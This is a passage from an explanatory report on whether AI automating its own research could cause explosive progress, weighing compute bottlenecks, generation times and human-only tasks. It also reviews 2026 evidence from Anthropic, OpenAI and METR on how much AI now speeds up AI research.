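| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

If σ is above 1, an explosion still depends on whether λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, only the researchers' share of the gain counts, so (1−γ)λ has to exceed β. In that case, a weight of two-thirds on compute would lower Chan and colleagues' r from 1.39 to about 0.46, and the loop would fade.

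If σ is below 1, the ceiling on effort stops the acceleration unless β is negative. A negative β would mean that improvements get easier to find as software gets better, so progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how much the companies increased their compute per employee. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. The headcounts came from a business database and the compute prices from chip rental rates. Some wages came from financial statements, but others from job advertisements and salary websites.

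The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

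Both estimates are sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards, the baseline figure falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Another way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu call qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. In theory, a σ of 0.89 would eventually stop the loop. But as the table shows, effort could first grow about 300-fold, so the difference between 0.89 and 1 might matter little in practice.

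The estimate near zero has a different weakness. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, so the data cannot show whether companies ever replaced experiments with extra staff. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that puts OpenAI's research compute far above a third of its training compute. A different ratio would not affect the result if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

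People who doubt that chips would stop the loop argue that more or better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. Suppose a company has enough research compute for a third of a frontier-sized training run. If its researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, they can do about 333 experiments. If AI researchers learn to get the same information from runs a tenth as large as those, they can do about 3,333 on the same chips. The number of useful experiments would then grow as AI improved, even if σ were close to zero.

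This reply is weakest for improvements that work only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading ones. Gundlach's team retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If small runs miss many of the gains that appear in large ones, a company cannot rely on small runs to find its next improvement.

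A simple formula shows how this could halt progress altogether. Let capability *C* depend on the quality of the algorithms *A* and the training compute *T*:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles *C* from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 leaves *C* at 100, because the company lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithms. If *T* then rises to 20, *C* jumps to 400. A shortage of chips could delay the gains from algorithms that researchers had already found, though real progress would not stop so abruptly.

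The difference between the two growth rates also suggests how far off existing estimates of r could be. If a company with a fixed stock of chips could improve only at the slower rate, r would fall by more than half, from Chan and colleagues' 1.39 to about 0.6. This is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which would already have enough chips to benefit from most of the known large-scale improvements. It would have more trouble with improvements that need ten or a hundred times as many chips as it owns.

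### Each trip round the loop takes time

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if AI researchers became slightly more capable every second. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it, and later trains a successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this with feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them. The volume therefore rises in steps too short to notice, whereas each step in AI could take months.

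These steps make a finite-time singularity much harder to reach. If every pass through the loop takes at least a day, only a finite number of passes can happen before any given date. Each pass adds a finite improvement, so however fast the improvements grow, AI can become enormously better by that date but not infinitely better.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips around the loop fit into a finite time. If the trips take 1 year, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years. Trips of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord shows that once infinitely many trips do fit, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and adding the same small amount every time would be enough.

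He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of making them faster. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. In the model, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

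Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come close to zero. He estimates that some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, while improving the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

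To see how much difference a three-month training run would make, we can suppose that the AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' example, where r is 1.39, improve only when a new model arrives every three months. Between models, they keep finding better software at the speed their current ability allows, and the next model includes everything they have found.

| Time since automation | Software quality if improvements take effect at once | Software quality if AI researchers improve every three months |
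|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 months | 13 times | 5 times |
| 18 months | About 1,900 times | 18 times |
| 24 months | The equation has already reached infinity | 110 times |
| 30 months | – | About 2,000 times |
| 36 months | – | About 330,000 times |

With the delay, growth no longer reaches a singularity, but it still becomes faster than any exponential. Reaching tenfold speed takes a little over three years, compared with 17 months in the original example. By then the software would have improved about a millionfold, which is the lowest of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of its limits, so it might reach its limit before progress speeds up tenfold. The table also assumes conditions that favor faster progress, because in practice an idea found halfway through a training run may have to wait for the next one.

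A company could shorten its training runs as its software improved. If efficiency doubled, it could train an equally good model in half the time. To get a better model, it would have to use some of the gain on quality, so each run would shorten by less. It could also improve an existing model through further training, which takes less time than starting again. Three months is therefore a reasonable figure for one kind of loop, but it isn't a fixed minimum for all AI progress.

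Ord expects a minimum generation time to divide an explosion into phases. While AI takes over the research and the loop gets shorter, growth is faster than exponential. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, AI might improve by about the same percentage each time through it, which produces exponential growth at a much higher rate than today's. Later, progress slows as the software nears some limit. For a technology forecast, the fast exponential phase could matter more than whether there is a singularity. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

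Early measurements would not show which course AI was on. If some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would be about 300 times higher after a year but would never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

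### The tasks AI cannot yet do

Automation could also leave some of the work to people. In the Amdahl's law example, the 5% left to people capped the speed-up at twentyfold. A company could exceed that cap by moving all its staff to the remaining 5% and by changing its methods to rely less on the tasks that people still do.

Tadepalli's model allows for both. It divides AI research into many tasks. "Capability" is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. This definition of efficiency is unusually broad because it treats better work on a task as equivalent to more work. An AI system that writes better code with the same compute therefore counts as more efficient.

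Tadepalli separates the two because he shares Chan and colleagues' doubt that enough mediocre researchers could replace a genius, as ordinary growth models imply.

If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the company has unlimited computing power for those tasks, the people doing the rest still limit total research to:

limit = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

*L* is the research the human staff could do alone. In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. It is a different quantity from Whitfill and Wu's trade-off between researchers and compute. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is zero, and automating 95% of them allows at most a twentyfold gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit rises to about 2,000-fold. Human bottlenecks could therefore be severe or almost harmless, depending on σ, which he has to take from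 models of the wider economy.

In this model, the loop keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If efficiency rises but the human share of the work shrinks too slowly, people slow the whole process. If capability rises without efficiency, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the company has no more AI labour than before. A company with enough chips for the work of 10,000 researchers would still have only 10,000, spread across a wider range of jobs.

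Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return to research, which has to be above 1. The return for efficiency is close to the r used so far, but concerns the cost of running AI systems rather than training them. He estimates that efficiency has recently improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithmic units, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

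Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

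More training compute has also helped lengthen the horizon. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software, so the horizon would double about every nine months if the stock of chips stayed fixed. After accounting for how tasks can only partly replace one another, he estimates the return for capability at 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty, he made 200,000 random draws of the inputs from the ranges he considered plausible:

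| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the noisy published evidence, so, as he says, it is not a probability of an explosion. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined. The model produced no explosions in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but produced one in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

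The lead for capability may depend too much on the time horizon. The method assumes that length is the only thing that stops AI from doing a task, so a system that can do eight-hour tasks can do every shorter one. Ord warns that the horizon could become infinite while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. If some short tasks stay with people because they need judgement, such as deciding which result to trust, a longer horizon will not automate them.

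The efficiency figure also depends heavily on how Tadepalli measures research effort. He uses staff growth. If he instead used Ho and Whitfill's measure for OpenAI, which also counts compute and grows 3.2-fold a year, his return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, so the loop could fail for lack of chips even in a draw that meets both his conditions. His model could also underestimate the loop. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as higher efficiency on one task. And because it always leaves some tasks to people, it cannot describe full automation.

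Cunningham and colleagues explain how the growth spurts they expect might end. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of the second to almost nothing, the total cost only halves. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already gets half of their maximum performance, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where researchers can check an improvement cheaply, such as in the cost of running a model, and smaller gains in the design of new kinds of network.

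### Chips and money can join the loop

Most of these obstacles are worst when the stock of chips is fixed. But better AI systems can help design chips, and they bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. Together, these feedback loops might accelerate even if each would fade on its own.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek work out the general condition for accelerating progress in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the method is to make a matrix, or square table, of how strongly each input, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of every other input. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

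Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the quality of software makes software improve 2^0.7 (about 1.6) times as fast in absolute terms, and doubling the quality of hardware makes software improve 2^0.4 (about 1.3) times as fast. Software that has doubled in quality must improve twice as fast to keep its percentage growth rate steady, so neither gain is enough on its own. If both inputs double, the gains multiply to 2^1.1, or about 2.1 times, and the growth rate rises. Now suppose hardware responds in the same way, with an exponent of 0.7 for its own quality and 0.4 for the quality of software. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of exponents is then 1.1, which is above 1, so software and hardware accelerate together.

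Money could sustain a loop even without better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability increases a company's revenue by 1.5%, the company raises its spending on training compute by the same percentage, and a 1% rise in training compute increases capability by 0.8%. The strength of this loop is 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, which is above 1, so the loop accelerates. These numbers are invented too, and Cunningham and colleagues note that several of the links have no good estimates.

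These loops are slow because new chip factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow growth in compute. The chip and economic loops therefore make it less likely that AI progress fades permanently, but they don't make it much more likely that decades of progress happen in one year.

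A forecaster could reasonably expect a burst of software progress that slows when chips run short and speeds up again as new ones arrive. The stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that pace continued, companies would have more than ten times as many chips after two years. Those chips would arrive too late to help in the first months after full automation, but early enough to affect most technology forecasts.

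### Limits that people choose

People could also slow the loop on purpose, as Amodei has urged AI companies to do. Ord lists measures that companies or governments might take, including monthly limits on capability gains, pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on particular forms of self-improvement. Forecasts like Davidson and Houlden's, which gives a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, assume that nobody takes any of these measures.

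Tadepalli argues that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, because it is probably the weaker part of the loop. At his central estimate, cutting the return for efficiency by about 6% would bring it down to 1. In his model, progress could then continue but would not keep accelerating, however quickly AI learned new tasks.

The policy would be harder to carry out than the small percentage makes it seem. Efficiency growth is the most uncertain number in the model. If it is at the top of Tadepalli's range, which is more than twice his central estimate, a government would have to cut the return by more than half. It would also have to persuade companies to give up savings on one of their main costs. A return of 1 would still not prevent the initial jump in speed when a large AI workforce started work.

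A minimum time between generations might be easier to enforce, because training a leading model takes many chips for a long time. In the earlier example, a new generation of AI researchers every three months made software about 330,000 times better after three years, but with a six-month gap it would be about 540 times better. The rule would have to cover any upgrade that made the AI researchers more capable, since companies could otherwise improve the same model through further training or better scaffolding.

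How much a slowdown delays new technology depends on who slows down. If the leading company stopped but its closest rival, six months behind, carried on, new technology would arrive about six months later. An agreement that covered every leading company could delay progress for as long as it held.

The effect of a pause also depends on what the companies stop. If they paused software research for a year but kept buying chips at the present rate, they would restart with over three times as many chips. They could then run more AI researchers and more experiments than before, so they would probably recover part of the lost year. If they also stopped building new data centres, they would have much less extra computing power to help them catch up.

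Forecasters should reduce the probability of extreme scenarios by a larger fraction than that of moderate ones, because people are more likely to intervene when progress is extremely fast. Davidson and Houlden's 60% consists of about a 40% chance of three to ten years' progress in one year and a 20% chance of more than ten. If a forecaster thinks people would prevent a quarter of the moderate cases and half of the extreme ones, those chances fall to 30% and 10%, and the total falls from 60% to 40%. These fractions are invented, and good evidence for choosing them will be scarce until governments or companies have tried to enforce limits on AI progress, but leaving them out of a forecast is equivalent to setting both to zero.

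## How much AI research AI does in 2026

AI systems now do much of the day-to-day work of AI research, mostly under human direction. It is harder to tell how much this speeds up the research. AI companies hold most of the evidence, and they publish more about the work AI does than about the resulting progress.

### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs itself. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

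Even when AI writes a large share of the code, it can speed up research as a whole much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time and AI now does it instantly. By Amdahl's law, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because planning experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since a line count ignores quality. Some of the code also does work that people would never have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes did not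 bring the next model four years closer.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind it, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from spotting a problem to deploying the solution. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so people were still directing Claude closely in about two-thirds of the work.

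Anthropic drew these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. A share of the work also gives little information about which work matters most. The figure could keep rising as Claude led more routine tasks, while progress still depended on how quickly people made the important decisions.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than people had worked. These figures measure how long the agents ran, and an agent could spend eight hours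 on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse.

The agents often needed help. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks. The agents did more of every type of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote. This doesn't prove that AI has little influence on planning, since a short plan can matter a great deal. But OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

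### Carrying out research and choosing it

Claude has improved fastest at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about three times on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs have not become 52 times faster.

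Claude has also run a whole project on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap that the supervision closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

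To test research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so a company that always followed the AI's suggestion would probably do worse than its researchers do now.

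Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and a 2026 study that found weaknesses in judgement and execution in four autonomous projects. They also note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but fail most complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted paper shows such work is possible, but not how many failed attempts a company would have to pay for or check.

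### How much more people get done

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey, published that May, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

People can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much current systems help, but it is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated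 R&D" section* raises a similar concern about the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and criticises the company for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

### The strength of the loop

Even an accurate productivity figure would not show whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to work this out using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For self-sustaining acceleration, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

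return to R&D × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI response to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to R&D is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, much like the historical estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues assume both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. For the last number, they compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute and assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as more compute does. This gives about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

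The missing number is how much one ECI point adds to research effort. The condition requires it to be at least:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or 15%

At that level, each improvement leads to another of about the same size. A model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%, which eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 15%, which adds about one more point (6.5 × 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

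The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's researchers now get four times as much done, the average gain per point is:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the gain would have to be nearly twelvefold.

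The 9% is probably too high. It relies on the staff poll's fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs chips, so research effort grows less than human output does. If people and chips each contributed half, a fourfold gain in human output would only double research effort, or add about 4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, because the poll asked about Mythos Preview but the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's.

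The 15% is also uncertain, because estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely. The table below changes only this rate, using several values that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to R&D | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

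With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year, and at 6.5 points per unit, the two together would add about 25 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. Threefold growth would give about 17, which is much closer.

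The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how much of its research spending goes to those agents. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving as quickly, the return to R&D is below 1 and each ECI point has to add more.

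METR researchers who helped write the paper call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is the extent to which better models speed up the search for better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 were too weak to be of much use. An average over 16 points could therefore hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised output by only 30%, the last eight must have roughly tripled it for the total increase to be fourfold. That is about 14% per point, just short of the threshold.

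Newer staff estimates are higher still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is about the gain the threshold requires over 16 points, and a model more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need an even larger gain. METR, which saw the polls, calls them very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain can't be taken as the whole company's.

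### Whether AI is improving faster

A more direct approach is to measure how fast AI systems are improving. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI system completes half the time, rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

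But the time horizon can no longer show whether progress is speeding up. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Once a model can do nearly all of a test's longest tasks, the test can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

The ECI has not reached such a limit, and by Epoch AI's figures the leading score has risen fairly steadily since 2024. The rise accelerated around 2024, but Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code then, so automated research cannot explain most of the acceleration.

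AI could have taken over a lot of research since then without making the index rise faster, because keeping the same pace takes more and more research effort. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. A fourfold boost from AI would cover only about 15 months of that growth. Without that boost, companies would have had to hire more people or accept slower progress.

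Other parts of the work may also have failed to keep up. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Chips are scarce too. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, computing for reinforcement learning soon shifted to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall in Astra's use. The company evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them. Even when AI speeds up research, the results appear in the index only after a company has trained and tested a new model, which can take months.

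### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR had access to confidential data, staff and the results of unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR says the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

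METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. If these figures are right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). This fits Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

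Software progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of the earlier progress came from software and half from compute. If so, and if compute kept contributing 0.5, software's contribution rose from 0.5 to 1.4. That makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, or about 2.4 times if only AI's part of the gain counts.

These figures also provide a rough check on the strength of the loop that doesn't rely on staff polls. If software progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, a 2.4-fold gain over 16 ECI points is about 6% per point. If research teams get in one another's way so much that four times the effort only doubles the pace, the figure is about 11%. Both are below 15%, although the most recent points may have added more than the average.

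METR's finding could be misleading for several reasons. The 1.9 comes from an index that Anthropic itself uses, and METR says its tasks are easy to check, so the index could exaggerate the real improvement. A company may also tune its models for its own tests. When the writer Ramez Naam tried to put Anthropic's internal score for Mythos Preview on the same scale as public scores, the gain looked less impressive. Progress before October 2025 might also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

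Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

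The steadier trend in Epoch AI's index does not necessarily contradict METR's finding. Epoch AI tracks the best released models from all companies, while METR studied only Anthropic and included unreleased models. If Anthropic's speed-up is real and its competitors have sped up similarly, Epoch AI's trend should steepen as the newer models come out. If it doesn't, METR's figure probably reflects the choice of tests or a gain that only Anthropic has made.

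A speed-up of 1.9 times is already close to the little over twofold that Davidson's calculator gives for full automation without an explosion. But Anthropic has not fully automated its research. Its staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Either Davidson's guesses were too cautious or METR's measure overstates the change.

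Doubling the pace is not self-sustaining acceleration, though METR thinks progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of an obstacle large enough to stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

A technology forecast that assumes AI will keep improving at its 2024–25 pace may already be too slow, even if AI self-improvement never becomes self-sustaining. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the next five years would produce roughly as much AI progress as ten years at the old rate.

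## From better AI to finished technologies

Faster AI progress brings a fusion plant or an ageing treatment forward only if AI systems get better at fusion or biology, and only if experiments and construction can keep up with their ideas. AI's record in mathematics and biology gives some evidence on the first condition. Past drug trials and power plant projects bear on the second, because they show how much time there is to save in testing and construction.

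### Why the gains may stay narrow

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms raise both narrow capabilities (skill at AI research) and broad ones (skill at the rest of the economy's work). Because the loop needs only the narrow ones, it can accelerate while broad capabilities improve at a steady or even a falling rate. The outcome depends on the passthrough, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%:

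growth in broad capabilities = passthrough × growth in algorithmic efficiency

In the earlier example with r at 1.39, each doubling of software raised its growth rate by 31%. Suppose each doubling also cut the passthrough by 30%, a figure invented for illustration. After three doublings, the software would improve 2.2 times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would improve 23% more slowly than at the start.

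The passthrough could fall because of how AI systems now learn. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have found a substitute for this data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and the model learns from the results. But for a question such as whether a drug slows ageing, a single check can take years and thousands of patients.

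The gap might also close. An AI system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues think such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Seven hundred papers

Mathematics is the clearest case of rapid progress in a field where results are easy to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version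 of its chatbot.

Nobody yet knows how many of the results are right. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but the share with errors is probably higher, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

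Even a Lean proof guarantees only what its code states. In September, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes.

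The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for a person to check. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he now assumes that a proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, but that people may need years to understand the solutions.

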